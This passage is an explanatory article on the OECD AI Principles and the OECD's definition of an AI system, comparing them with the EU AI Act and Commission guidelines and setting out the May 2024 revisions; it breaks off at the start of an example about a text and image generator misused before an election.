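# The OECD AI Principles and Definition of an AI System, as Explained on the AI Wonk Blog

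## The blog, the 2019 Principles and the two revisions

The OECD AI Principles are ten guidelines on artificial intelligence, five for everyone who builds or runs AI systems and five for governments. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that now has 38 member countries, adopted them in May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. They form the core of a longer legal text, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which also defines its terms, most importantly "AI system". The OECD has revised the Recommendation twice, changing the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and the Principles in May 2024.

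Three posts on The AI Wonk, the blog of the OECD's AI policy website, OECD.AI, explain these texts in plain language. The OECD launched the website in February 2020. It describes the blog as a space where guest contributors and members of its Network of Experts on AI "share their experiences and research". The network is an informal group of specialists from government, business, academia and civil society. OECD staff also write for the blog. For example, John Leo Tarver, who edited and managed it from 2019 to 2026 according to an OECD profile, co-wrote a post on AI incident reporting in March 2025.

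### What weight a post carries

The blog has a wide range of contributors. In September 2026 an OECD working group wrote about governments' use of AI agents, and five days later Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter wrote about how the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), a G7 initiative, fits with the EU's AI Act. Another post, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, gives the software company Salesforce's view of the Hiroshima reporting scheme.

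Under the blog's disclaimer, the opinions in every post are its authors' alone and may differ from the official position of the OECD and its members. The disclaimer applies equally to a company's opinion piece and an explanation of the OECD's own definition, but the two deserve different treatment. The writers of the explanatory posts use "we" for the OECD ("we decided not to define 'AI'"; "We published the definition on LinkedIn") and plainly know the drafting from the inside, so their posts are good evidence of what the drafters had in mind. But the posts are not an interpretation that any government has agreed to, and where a post and the Recommendation differ, the Recommendation prevails.

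The posts are also less precise than legal texts. The one on the new definition calls the responsible committee the "Committee for Digital Economic Policy" instead of the Committee on Digital Economy Policy. The error is harmless, but it is a reason to take any wording that matters directly from the Recommendation. Even that needs some care, because the OECD's published version opens with several pages of background information, under a disclaimer much like the blog's. The text that ministers adopted begins at the words "THE COUNCIL".

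The explanatory memorandum, which explains the revised definition element by element, has more authority than the blog but less than the law. The OECD's Digital Policy Committee (the current name of the committee just mentioned) approved it in December 2023. A passage in a post that quotes the memorandum therefore has more authority than one that gives only the writers' own interpretation.

### The three posts, their authors and their dates

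*Updates to the OECD's definition of an AI system explained* sets out the changes to the definition's wording and the reasons for them. The Living Library, a site that reposts writing on governance, credits the post to Stuart Russell, the computer scientist and textbook author, but the Digital Government Hub, an online library for public officials, lists Karine Perset. Perset is deputy head of the OECD division that covers AI, and her OECD profile identifies her as an AI Wonk contributor, though that doesn't show that she wrote this post. Joint authorship is the most likely explanation, since posts on the blog can have several authors (Tarver's had four, including Perset), but a careful citation would name only OECD.AI and the title. The post describes the approval of 8 November 2023 as recent and promises further details "later this year", so it dates from the last weeks of 2023.

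*What is AI?*, a post on how far AI can be separated from other software, summarises the memorandum, often in the memorandum's own words. It describes the memorandum as "just released", so it dates from March 2024 or very soon after. *Evolving with innovation*, published after the ministerial meeting of 2–3 May 2024, presents the revised Principles and argues for them. It is the most promotional of the three, calling the Principles "a universal blueprint" and the OECD "an ideal platform". For these two posts as well, OECD.AI is the safe name to cite, without an individual author.

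### How the OECD made the Recommendation

The OECD began policy work on AI with a forum in 2016 and a conference in 2017. In May 2018 its digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group to work out what principles might foster trust in AI. More than 50 people joined from governments, industry, civil society, trade unions, universities and the technical community. Wonki Min, a vice-minister at Korea's science ministry, chaired the group. The OECD's list of participants shows that he also chaired the parent committee. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's final paper into a draft Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14–15 March.

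The OECD Council adopted the Recommendation at a meeting of ministers on 22 May 2019. The OECD's 36 members at the time signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The process took a year from the decision to form a group. That is quick for an agreement among this many governments, and the generality of the text probably helped.

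A month later, at the Osaka summit, G20 leaders took up the G20 AI Principles, which were drawn from the Recommendation. A version of the text thus gained recognition from governments that had not joined the OECD's own, including those of China and India. The leaders "welcomed" the G20 Principles according to the OECD's background pages to the Recommendation, but "endorsed" them according to OECD.AI's history of the project.

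The older documents use "AIGO" for the expert group of 2018–19, while the newer ones use it for the Working Party on AI Governance. The OECD created the working party, a permanent body of government delegates, in 2022, and it prepared both revisions.

### The ten Principles

These are the headings in force since May 2024. 1.1 to 1.5 are the values-based principles, and 2.1 to 2.5 are the recommendations to governments. The full heading of 1.2 begins "Respect for the rule of law".

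| No. | Heading | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | AI that does people and the planet good |
| 1.2 | Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | People's rights, with human oversight of AI |
| 1.3 | Transparency and explainability | Enough information to understand an output and contest it |
| 1.4 | Robustness, security and safety | Systems that stay safe even under foreseeable misuse |
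| 1.5 | Accountability | Traceable decisions and continuing risk management |
| 2.1 | Investing in AI research and development | Public and private money for trustworthy AI |
| 2.2 | Fostering an inclusive AI-enabling ecosystem | Access to data, computing power and know-how |
| 2.3 | Shaping an enabling interoperable governance and policy environment for AI | Room for testing, and rules that fit together across borders |
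| 2.4 | Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation | Skills, and help for workers whom AI displaces |
| 2.5 | International co-operation for trustworthy AI | Common technical standards and comparable statistics |

Older documents use three headings that changed in 2024. Before then, Principle 1.2 was "Human-centred values and fairness", 2.2 was "Fostering a digital ecosystem for AI", and 2.3 lacked the words "interoperable governance". *Evolving with innovation*, a post about the revision, still lists "human-centred values" among the terms that the OECD preferred to the vaguer "ethics". The phrase remains in the body of Principle 1.2, but no longer in its heading.

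People also count the Principles differently. *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2024), a report to ministers, uses "OECD AI Principles" for all ten. People who speak of "the five OECD principles" usually mean 1.1 to 1.5. The difference matters when someone asks whether a government has acted on the Principles, because only a government can carry out 2.1 to 2.5.

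### What a Recommendation binds an Adherent to

An Adherent is a government or body that has committed itself to the Recommendation, whether or not it belongs to the OECD. The OECD explains that Recommendations "are not legally binding" but represent a political commitment and carry "an expectation that Adherents will do their best to implement them". Among the OECD's other legal instruments, Decisions bind every member that does not abstain, and international agreements bind their parties.

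The wording fits that description. The Council "recommends" that Adherents promote and implement the five values-based principles, and it "calls on" AI actors to do the same according to their roles. AI actors are the organisations and people who play an active part in the life of an AI system, including those who only deploy or operate one. Companies do not sign the Principles, and an accusation that a firm has breached them may embarrass it but has no legal force unless a national law or contract has incorporated the principle in question. Some of the recommendations to governments are worded even more gently. Under 2.1, for instance, governments "should consider" long-term public investment in research.

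The Recommendation contains no penalties, no complaints procedure and no deadlines for governments. Its only deadline is for the Digital Policy Committee, which must report to the Council on how Adherents are implementing the Recommendation and whether it is still relevant.

*Evolving with innovation* argues that the Principles' non-binding status is a strength because it lets each country adapt them to its own conditions "at a manageable pace" while still holding to a common standard. The argument has some merit, since countries with very different legal systems could all sign a text that expects best efforts in a shared direction. But the same flexibility makes it hard to tell when an Adherent has fallen short, because any pace may count as manageable. The post also calls adoption of the Principles "a strong commitment by governments to implement them in their national frameworks". That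 is slightly stronger than "do their best", which more accurately describes what governments promised.

### Two revisions in six months

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2019 | The Council adopts the Recommendation |
| 16 October 2023 | The Digital Policy Committee approves a new draft definition of an AI system |
| 8 November 2023 | The Council adopts the new definition |
| 15 December 2023 | The committee approves the explanatory memorandum |
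| 5 March 2024 | The OECD publishes the memorandum |
| 3 May 2024 | The Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopts the revised Principles |

The Recommendation has existed in three versions under the same reference number, OECD/LEGAL/0449. For about six months, from November 2023 to May 2024, the new definition appeared alongside the old Principles. The date of a law or company policy that cites "the OECD Recommendation" can therefore help readers tell which wording its drafters used.

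The OECD updated the definition half a year before the full revision. In 2019 the Council had instructed the committee to report within five years, by May 2024. Work on that report was under way in 2023 when the member countries agreed to update the definition "urgently before finalising the full report", according to the OECD's post on the update.

The post gives two reasons for changing the definition. The first was technical accuracy, particularly about generative AI, which produces text, images or video. The 2019 wording covered systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, and a reader could wonder whether a chatbot's essay was any of these. The second reason was strategic, because the EU and Japan were preparing their own rules and the OECD wanted their definitions to match its own. According to the post, alignment would reinforce the OECD's "foundational position in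 the international AI governance landscape". The Recommendation's background pages mention a "window of opportunity" and stress technical accuracy, but they cite alignment only as a reason for replacing the word "real" with "physical". The blog is therefore the more informative source on the strategic reason, despite its disclaimer.

According to the OECD, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI had both adopted the updated definition by 24 April 2024, the date of the OECD's report to ministers. If the definition had been updated with the rest of the revision on 3 May, it would have come too late for either. There is less evidence that Japan adopted the definition. The report mentions Japanese government initiatives that refer to the Principles, but it does not mention the definition in connection with them. Only *Evolving with innovation* lists Japan among the jurisdictions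 taking up the OECD's definitions.

The Council then revised the Principles once the report was ready. The report concluded that the Recommendation remained "fit for purpose overall" but needed updates, mostly because of generative AI. The revised text also sets a new reporting schedule, with the committee's next report due within five years of the revision, so by May 2029, and later reports up to ten years apart. That is a long gap for AI, but the Council can act between reports when its members want to, as it did when it changed the definition early.

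### How many governments have signed

The number of adhering countries rose from 42 in May 2019 to 46 by December 2023. The 46 were the OECD's 38 members and eight non-members: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Colombia and Costa Rica had joined the OECD since May 2019. The report to ministers counts the European Union separately. *Evolving with innovation*, published a few weeks later, includes it, for a total of 47 jurisdictions. Most EU countries are Adherents in their own right, but Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus were not at the end of 2023.

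The Principles probably now have 48 adherents. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, and Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) describes it as one of ten non-member states to have done so. Saudi Arabia and the eight earlier non-members make nine. If the tenth is the EU, loosely counted as a state, the total is 48; if it is another country that adhered without much notice, the total is 49. The OECD's overview page still gives 47, which excludes Saudi Arabia. That page links to a list of adherents, where readers can check a particular country.

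Membership of the Global Partnership on AI does not mean that a country has signed the Recommendation. The partnership, which joined forces with the OECD in July 2024, has had 46 member countries since February 2026. They include India, Senegal and Serbia, none of which was among the Adherents of December 2023.

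## How to decide whether a system counts as AI

Under both the OECD's and the EU's definitions, whether software counts as AI depends mostly on whether it "infers" how to produce its output. The other elements rule out very little, since almost any program runs on a machine, serves some objective and produces something that can have an effect. Neither definition specifies how much inference is enough, and some of the answers in the EU's official guidance are hard to reconcile with each other.

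### The three wordings

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act contains the definition that decides whether software falls under the Act's rules for AI systems.

| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | Same | Same |
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | As OECD 2023 |
| What it does | Can "make" outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | As OECD 2023 |
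| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | Adds "content"; "such as" leaves the list open | As OECD 2023 |
| Environments | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | As OECD 2023 |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | As OECD 2019 |
| Adaptiveness | Not mentioned | Systems also vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

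The EU's definition of an AI system is still current. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, but in Article 3 it only redefined "safety component" and added definitions of smaller companies. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to the AI system definition.

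The AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and many other texts take their definitions from the OECD. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and traces most of the regulatory and standards definitions to the OECD's work.

### Why the OECD changed each element

The OECD's post on the update gives a reason for each change. "Human-defined" went because people do not write down every objective that an AI system pursues. *What is AI?*, the OECD post that summarises the explanatory memorandum, distinguishes four kinds of objective, which can overlap:

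- Some objectives are explicit. The developer writes them into the system, for instance as a function to maximise. Game-playing programs, planning algorithms and simple classifiers work this way.
- Some are implicit in rules. A driving system may have a rule to stop at red lights, while the purpose of the rule, avoiding accidents, appears nowhere in the code.
- Some are implicit in training data. A language model learns to imitate what people write, and its developers may not know what aims it has picked up from the text.
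- Some are not fully known in advance. A recommender system can use people's feedback to narrow down what they want.

According to the OECD's memorandum, a system's objectives always trace back to the human who began its development.

The change to "infers" is more important. In machine learning, "inference" usually means the step in which a finished system turns an input into an output. The memorandum uses "infer how to generate outputs" in a wider sense that also covers building the system, when a model is derived from data. The definition has to cover both phases to include both trained and hand-built systems. A trained spam filter may only apply a fixed formula at runtime, and all the learning that makes it AI happened earlier. In a hand-built reasoning system, people supply the knowledge during construction, and the system does its reasoning when it is used.

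The word "content" makes clear that the definition covers generative AI. "Physical" contrasts more clearly with "virtual" than "real" did, since things that happen online are real too.

The OECD added adaptiveness because some systems keep changing after deployment, like speech recognition that adjusts to its owner's voice. *What is AI?* calls the consequence for safety "highly significant" for regulation. If a system keeps learning after an inspector certifies it as safe or fair, the certificate no longer describes the system in use. The developer would need assurances for every future version, whatever data it learns from, which is much harder than testing a fixed system. The post suggests building automated tests into the adaptation process to catch any bias that develops in a system certified as fair, but says only that this helps "to some extent".

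### Where the EU text departs from the OECD's

The OECD dropped the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" because it could be misread. Presumably the worry was that people would think each system must run at several levels of autonomy, when the phrase meant that systems differ from one another. The EU kept the phrase in Article 3(1), where autonomy is one of the features that make something an AI system. The OECD instead mentions autonomy in a separate sentence that describes how AI systems vary.

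The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat autonomy as "a necessary condition" (paragraph 20). Adaptiveness is optional, because under the EU AI Act a system "may" exhibit it (paragraph 23). The Commission first published the guidelines in February 2025 and issued them as document C(2025) 5053 that July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

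A system can meet the autonomy condition even if a person has to type in every input, as long as it then produces the output by itself. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) points out that conventional software can meet it too, if autonomy means little more than automation. Whether a system counts as AI therefore depends almost entirely on whether it can infer.

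The Act describes inference in *Recital 12*, an explanatory paragraph that the European Commission reproduces on its website. The recital excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". It then lists two kinds of technique that enable inference: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches that work from encoded knowledge.

These statements are in some tension. The Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, even though all their rules came from doctors. One can reconcile them by saying that an expert system combines its rules to reach a conclusion nobody wrote down for the particular patient, whereas an ordinary script only carries out its instructions. But neither the recital nor the guidelines specify how much combining a system must do to count as AI.

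The guidelines also describe four groups of systems that may fall outside the definition, even though some of them can infer "in a narrow manner".

| Excluded group | What it covers | Examples in the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Aids to mathematical optimisation (paragraphs 42–45) | Tools that speed up or approximate established calculations | A learned shortcut for cloud physics in a weather model |
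| Basic data processing (46–47) | Fixed instructions, and software that only describes or displays data | Spreadsheets, sales dashboards |
| Classical heuristics (48) | Rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer | A minimax chess program |
| Simple prediction (49–51) | Systems whose results a basic statistical rule could match | Using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast |

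The general reason for these exclusions, given in paragraph 41, is that the systems have a limited ability to analyse patterns and "adjust autonomously their output". This is odd because the document has just made adaptiveness optional. Most trained models do not change while in use, and the Commission plainly does not want to exclude them all.

### A large language model

A chatbot built on a large language model is an AI system under both readings. Its developers derived the model from data by training it to predict the next word, and the chatbot generates content. The European Commission lists language models as an example of machine learning (paragraph 36) and mentions GPT technology, the kind behind ChatGPT, in connection with content (paragraph 56). The chatbot still counts as AI if its model stops learning after release.

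The only complication is where a model ends and a system begins. The OECD's memorandum describes a model as a "core component" of an AI system. Sun and colleagues propose a working boundary for neural networks, in which the trained parameters and architecture form the model, and an interface and any other components turn it into a system. They also criticise the OECD for blurring the distinction by describing models as representations of a system's environment in 2022 and as components for making inferences in 2024. The distinction between models and systems has legal effects in the EU because the AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models. That chapter is the first place to look for a company that publishes only model weights.

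### A chess program that searches moves

A classical chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and scores the positions it reaches with a formula that people wrote. It then uses a procedure called minimax to pick the move that leads to the best score if the opponent always chooses the reply that is worst for the program. The program does not need to learn anything from data.

The OECD's reading includes such programs. *What is AI?* discusses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an example of symbolic AI. Human engineers gave it the rules, which are enough for playing legal moves but not good ones. The OECD post attributes Deep Blue's strong play mainly to its enormous capacity to work out how a game might continue.

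Under the guidelines, the answer is much less clear. Paragraph 48 excludes a minimax chess program from the definition as an example of a classical heuristic, and stresses that it needs no prior learning from data. But paragraph 39 lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic-based techniques that enable inference, and such systems do not need to learn from data either. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), an analysis on a legal blog, raised this objection to the February draft, and the July text keeps both passages.

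The guidelines do not mention Deep Blue, but the Commission would probably exclude it, because paragraph 48 describes its basic method and is more specific than paragraph 39. A court could still decide otherwise based on recital 12. The same doubt affects software that searches for the best staff rota or delivery route. The OECD counts planning algorithms and combinatorial problem-solvers as AI systems with explicit objectives, but their makers cannot be sure that EU law does too.

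### Logistic regression

Logistic regression is a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default. It multiplies each fact about the borrower by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(default) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b))

People choose the form of the equation and the facts x that go into it. The computer finds the weights w and the constant b that best fit past cases.

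This is AI under the OECD's interpretation. Fitting the weights derives a model from data, and the OECD includes "simple classifiers" in its list of systems with explicit objectives.

Logistic regression is the most disputed case in the EU, and a lot of money depends on it, because banks and insurers use the method widely and the AI Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses. Paragraph 42 excludes systems used to improve or speed up "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". This could exclude logistic regression itself, or only tools that make such calculations faster. The next sentence seems to support the wider exclusion, because it says "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing.

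*AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), a statement from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), defends the narrower exclusion. It relies on paragraph 45, which separates adjustments that make a system compute better from adjustments to its "decision making models". On this reading, a regression that decides who gets a benefit falls in the second category, so it is AI. The council also objects that, under recital 12, the capacity to infer is what takes a system beyond basic data processing, so a model that can infer cannot be only basic data processing.

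The narrower exclusion is more convincing. The guidelines' example of supervised learning is a spam filter trained on labelled emails, and logistic regression is an ordinary way to build one. The Act's drafting history is less helpful. Poretschkin and Naeven report that a Council compromise draft named logistic regression as a machine-learning technique, but the final recital does not, and people can read that omission either way.

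Their paper also shows how small the difference between systems inside and outside the definition could become in practice. They grade systems by how far data, rather than people, determine how input becomes output. At Level 0, people fix everything. At Level 1, people fix the form and the data supply the numbers, as in plain logistic regression. At Level 2, the data also select among options that people have listed. At Level 3, the data build the structure, as in a decision tree. At Level 4, the data also shape the features the system uses to represent its input, as in deep neural networks. If paragraph 42 does exclude regression, Level 1 falls outside the definition, Level 3 falls inside it, and Level 2 is uncertain.

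The researchers then built two credit scorecards from the same public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. For one, an algorithm divided variables such as income into bands and chose which variables to use. For the other, people did both by hand using statistical tables. Both ended in a logistic regression. The automated card scored 0.8517 and the manual one 0.8502 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks defaulters above other borrowers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the automated card reaches Level 3 and the manual card only Level 1. Two lenders could therefore have almost equally accurate scorecards with only one subject to the AI Act, which would reward firms for doing the work by hand. Anyone who wants to rely on the exclusion should at least keep a record of how the whole scorecard was made, since this can't be worked out from the final equation.

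### A database filter

A query that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month is not AI under either reading. The European Commission gives nearly this example in paragraph 46. The OECD has no matching list of exclusions, but the query falls outside its definition because a person has specified exactly how to get from the input to the output, which leaves the system nothing to infer.

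The result is the same when a filter has much more serious consequences for the people it sorts, such as a fixed rule that rejects every benefit applicant above a certain income. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), a paper on public registers of the algorithms that governments use, cites a warning about this from Soizic Pénicaud and IA Ciudadana. They say that if the definition excludes rule-based automation, risky scoring and eligibility systems will be missing from the EU's database and from any national register that copies the AI Act's wording.

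### The dispute over breadth

People often complain that the OECD definition covers too much. A discussion on the forum of the Open Source Initiative, which has written its own definition of open source AI, is titled *Is the definition of "AI system" by the OECD too broad?* A contributor replied that "artificial intelligence" has been vague for decades, and that a definition that settled every case would not match how people use the phrase. The OECD acknowledges something similar in its post, describing "no clear red line but a continuum".

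The OECD responds to the complaint that its definition is too broad by saying that those who apply it may need to add criteria to narrow it for their own purposes. That is reasonable for the Recommendation. The OECD says the definition is meant to set out what counts as an AI system for the purposes of that text, and including a borderline system does little harm when the principles are non-binding. A legislator who copies the definition into a law with fines takes on the harder work of narrowing it.

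The EU did add criteria, but they have not worked well. Data Protection Report found no "obvious underlying logic" in which examples are included and which are excluded. The Irish council called it "bizarre" that paragraph 42 treats a method's long use as a sign that it is only basic data processing. The exclusion of simple prediction systems is also hard to reconcile with the OECD's warning that a simple system may still carry risk. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of how practitioners classify systems under the Act, used data gathered before the guidelines came out and found that users already often struggled to tell whether a system met the definition.

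Under the EU's AI Act, it is usually better to start with what a system is used for. Data Protection Report advises firms to ask first whether a use is prohibited, high-risk or subject to the transparency rules, and to argue about the definition only if a high-risk or transparency rule would otherwise apply. Most software will fall into none of these categories, so whether it counts as AI will hardly matter.

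The Commission has promised to update the guidelines as experience accumulates, but the July 2025 version still appears to be current. The Commission's separate guidelines on high-risk systems may clarify the definition sooner. According to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the draft, which was open for comment until 23 June 2026, also covers what counts as an AI system.

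## What the May 2024 revision asks for

The May 2024 revision changed the wording of the Principles but kept the number of values-based principles at five. Some secondary guides get the number wrong, such as Agent Liability's compliance guide, which describes seven, including new ones on security and information integrity. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the text that ministers adopted, covers both subjects under Principle 1.4, so there is no "Principle 7" for a company to report against.

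The table compares the main changes with the 2019 wording, which still stood in the previous version, OECD (2023).

| Clause | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Goals include "sustainable development" | Adds "environmental sustainability" |
| 1.2(a) | Lists rights and values to respect | Adds addressing misinformation and disinformation "amplified by AI" |
| 1.2(b) | Safeguards "such as capacity for human determination" | "human agency and oversight", with safeguards against misuse and unintended uses |
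| 1.3(i) | A general understanding of AI systems | Adds "their capabilities and limitations" |
| 1.3(iii) | People affected can understand the outcome | They get plain information on how the output came about, "where feasible and useful" |
| 1.3(iv) | People adversely affected can challenge the outcome, using plain information on factors and logic | They get information that enables a challenge |
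| 1.4(b) | No equivalent | Ways to override, repair or retire a system |
| 1.4(c) | No equivalent | Ways to strengthen information integrity, "where technically feasible" |
| 1.5(b) | Traceability, under 1.4 | Same duty, now under accountability |
| 1.5(c) | Risk management, under 1.4 | Adds responsible business conduct, "harmful" bias, and labour and intellectual property rights |

The Recommendation doesn't specify what evidence would show that a company has done these things. The most detailed official help is the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026), which two OECD committees approved in January 2026. The guidance is voluntary. The OECD warns that its examples are not an exhaustive checklist, but they suggest what records to ask for.

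### The lifecycle and the environment

The 2019 definition of the AI system lifecycle grouped planning, data collection and model building into one phase. The new definition is a single list that runs from planning to retirement. The OECD's report to ministers describes the two definitions as "substantively the same", and the OECD and the US standards institute NIST were already using the simpler form. But the new list usefully adds adapting "existing model(s)" to specific tasks, which makes it hard for a company that retrains someone else's model for its own product to claim it is outside the lifecycle.

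The environmental change to 1.1 is also small, since the 2019 text already mentioned "protecting natural environments". The report cites computing's energy use, water use and emissions, and reads the principle as endorsing energy-efficient AI. Figures on energy and water use would be the natural evidence that the principle is being followed, but the clause sets no limit and doesn't call for publishing them.

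### Misinformation and misuse (1.2)

AI actors should now address misinformation and disinformation as part of respecting human rights and democratic values. Both are false content, but only disinformation is spread to deceive. The OECD's report cites generative AI as the reason for the change, because convincing synthetic content could distort public debate and markets, incite violence and threaten democratic processes.

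The word "amplified" fits an algorithm that recommends a false story to millions of people better than a program that writes the story. The drafters almost certainly meant both, since the report mentions the "creation and propagation" of synthetic content, but a company that prefers the narrow reading can point to the wording.

The 2019 text mentioned foreseeable misuse only in 1.4, in connection with safety. Under 1.2, safeguards should now also protect people's rights when someone uses a system outside its intended purpose or misuses it, deliberately or by accident. According to the report, this is because AI systems are easy to repurpose, attackers will exploit them, and ordinary users make mistakes. A company therefore has a weak defence if it says only that it never intended such use. It would have to show that it looked for likely misuse before release, how it dealt with what it found,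 and who can step in. The OECD guidance makes this more manageable by asking companies to consider misuse that is "reasonably foreseeable".

The mention of privacy in the new heading adds emphasis but no new duty, since privacy was already in the text.

### What an affected person gains and loses (1.3)

Under the 2019 wording, an applicant whose loan a bank's AI system rejected could expect plain information on the factors and logic behind the decision, to use in challenging it. An approved applicant could expect to understand the outcome, but the text didn't specify what information this required.

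In the 2024 version, the plain information is instead meant to help people understand the system's output. Everyone affected can now expect it, whether or not the decision went against them. It can also include the sources of the data, and it covers content the system generates as well as decisions. The bank should also explain what its system can and cannot do.

The revision weakens the rejected applicant's claim to a plain explanation, though. The bank should give one only "where feasible and useful", and "and/or" in the list of what to explain lets it choose among the items. The clause on challenges no longer mentions plain language, factors or logic. A bank with an opaque model could say that an explanation isn't feasible. It would find it harder to refuse all information, because the clause on challenges has no such exception and whatever the bank provides must "enable" a challenge.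 The better reading is that the applicant should still get enough to contest the decision, such as the data the bank relied on, although the 2019 text made that clearer.

The OECD's report says only that Principle 1.3 would benefit from "some clarifications" and gives no reason for the new qualifier. "Useful" is the more worrying half of the qualifier because the text doesn't specify who judges usefulness, and a bank may think an explanation pointless when its customer would not. A bank that relies on the qualifier should at least be able to produce a written reason for withholding the explanation.

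This clause is worth checking in the original, because *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024), an otherwise helpful independent comparison, reverses the change. It says that plain information now relates to challenging an outcome rather than understanding it. It also reverses the change in terminology, which was from "outcome" to "output".

### Overriding a system, and information integrity (1.4)

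Under the new 1.4(b), there should be mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". The OECD's report links the clause to the "potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems", a key topic at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

The clause doesn't mention humans. The OECD's background pages to the Recommendation add the words "by human interaction", and Menaf's *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation* includes human intervention in its summary of the principle. An automatic cut-off could be enough to satisfy the adopted wording, although Principle 1.2 separately calls for human oversight.

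A company could show that it has a tested way to stop the system, a named person with the authority to use it, and a plan for customers who depend on the service. The OECD guidance recommends contingency plans, incident monitoring and a process for retiring systems without creating new risks. Developers who let anyone download their models have a harder problem, because they can't switch off other people's copies. They could argue that "as appropriate" excuses them. A critic could reply that they should have considered that before release, and the text doesn't settle the matter.

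The new 1.4(c) calls for mechanisms to "bolster information integrity". The Recommendation doesn't define the term, but the report describes it as people's ability to obtain accurate, evidence-based and varied information. One such mechanism is a mark that shows where a picture came from. The qualifier "where technically feasible" is narrower than the one in 1.3, since a method can be expensive or unpopular with users and still be technically feasible. Feasibility changes as techniques improve, so a company that relied on this exception in 2024 would need to check again now.

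Both clauses on false information protect freedom of expression. Under 1.2, AI actors should respect it along with other rights in "applicable international law", and under 1.4, mechanisms should ensure respect for it. The report presents countering false information and protecting freedom of expression as mutually supportive, because freedom of expression includes the freedom to seek and receive information. They often are, but a filter that blocks false claims will sometimes block true claims or satire, and the Recommendation has no rule for deciding such cases. Labels and records of origin cause fewer problems because they add information without removing any. A government that cited 1.4(c) to justify deleting its critics' posts would be ignoring the clause's protection of freedom of expression.

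The two new clauses in 1.4 don't specify who must act, but Principle 1.5 makes AI actors accountable for all the values-based principles, according to their roles.

### Records, risks and business partners (1.5)

The revision moved the duties on traceability and risk management from Principle 1.4 to 1.5 because, according to the OECD's report, they apply to every values-based principle and every phase of the lifecycle. As a result, records of datasets and decisions should now help answer questions about fairness and privacy as well as safety.

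The revision also affects anyone who counts policies by principle. Giardini and Fritz match 74 types of regulatory requirement to the Principles. After they adjusted their matching to the new text, accountability's share rose to 32% and Principle 1.4's share fell. No law had changed, so anyone comparing counts from before and after May 2024 could see a trend that doesn't exist.

"Responsible business conduct" is the OECD's term for how companies should prevent and deal with the harm they are involved in, including through suppliers and customers. The report expects AI actors to work increasingly with hardware providers, investors, rights holders and research institutions. As evidence of such conduct, a company could show an up-to-date register of its AI systems, a record of who accepted which risks, and contracts that let it get answers from its suppliers. The OECD guidance suggests setting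 thresholds for acceptable risk in advance, which makes it harder to justify a decision after the fact.

The revision changes "bias" to "harmful bias" because not every statistical bias is a problem. A medical system, for example, should treat age as relevant to some diseases. The report defines harmful bias as bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination, or reinforces stereotypes and inequalities. Companies could use the new wording to call their own bias harmless, so they should have to show how they tested its effects on different groups.

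The revision added intellectual property to the list of risks because of generative AI. The report mentions unlicensed material in training data, outputs that may infringe copyright, and uncertainty over who owns AI-generated work. The clause doesn't resolve these issues. A company should manage the risk of infringement, but national law determines what counts as infringement.

### A company that deploys a text and image generator

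A company might license a model, adapt it and sell a service that generates text and images. Shortly before a local election, a user could generate a realistic picture of a candidate taking a bribe and a news article to go with it, then post both.

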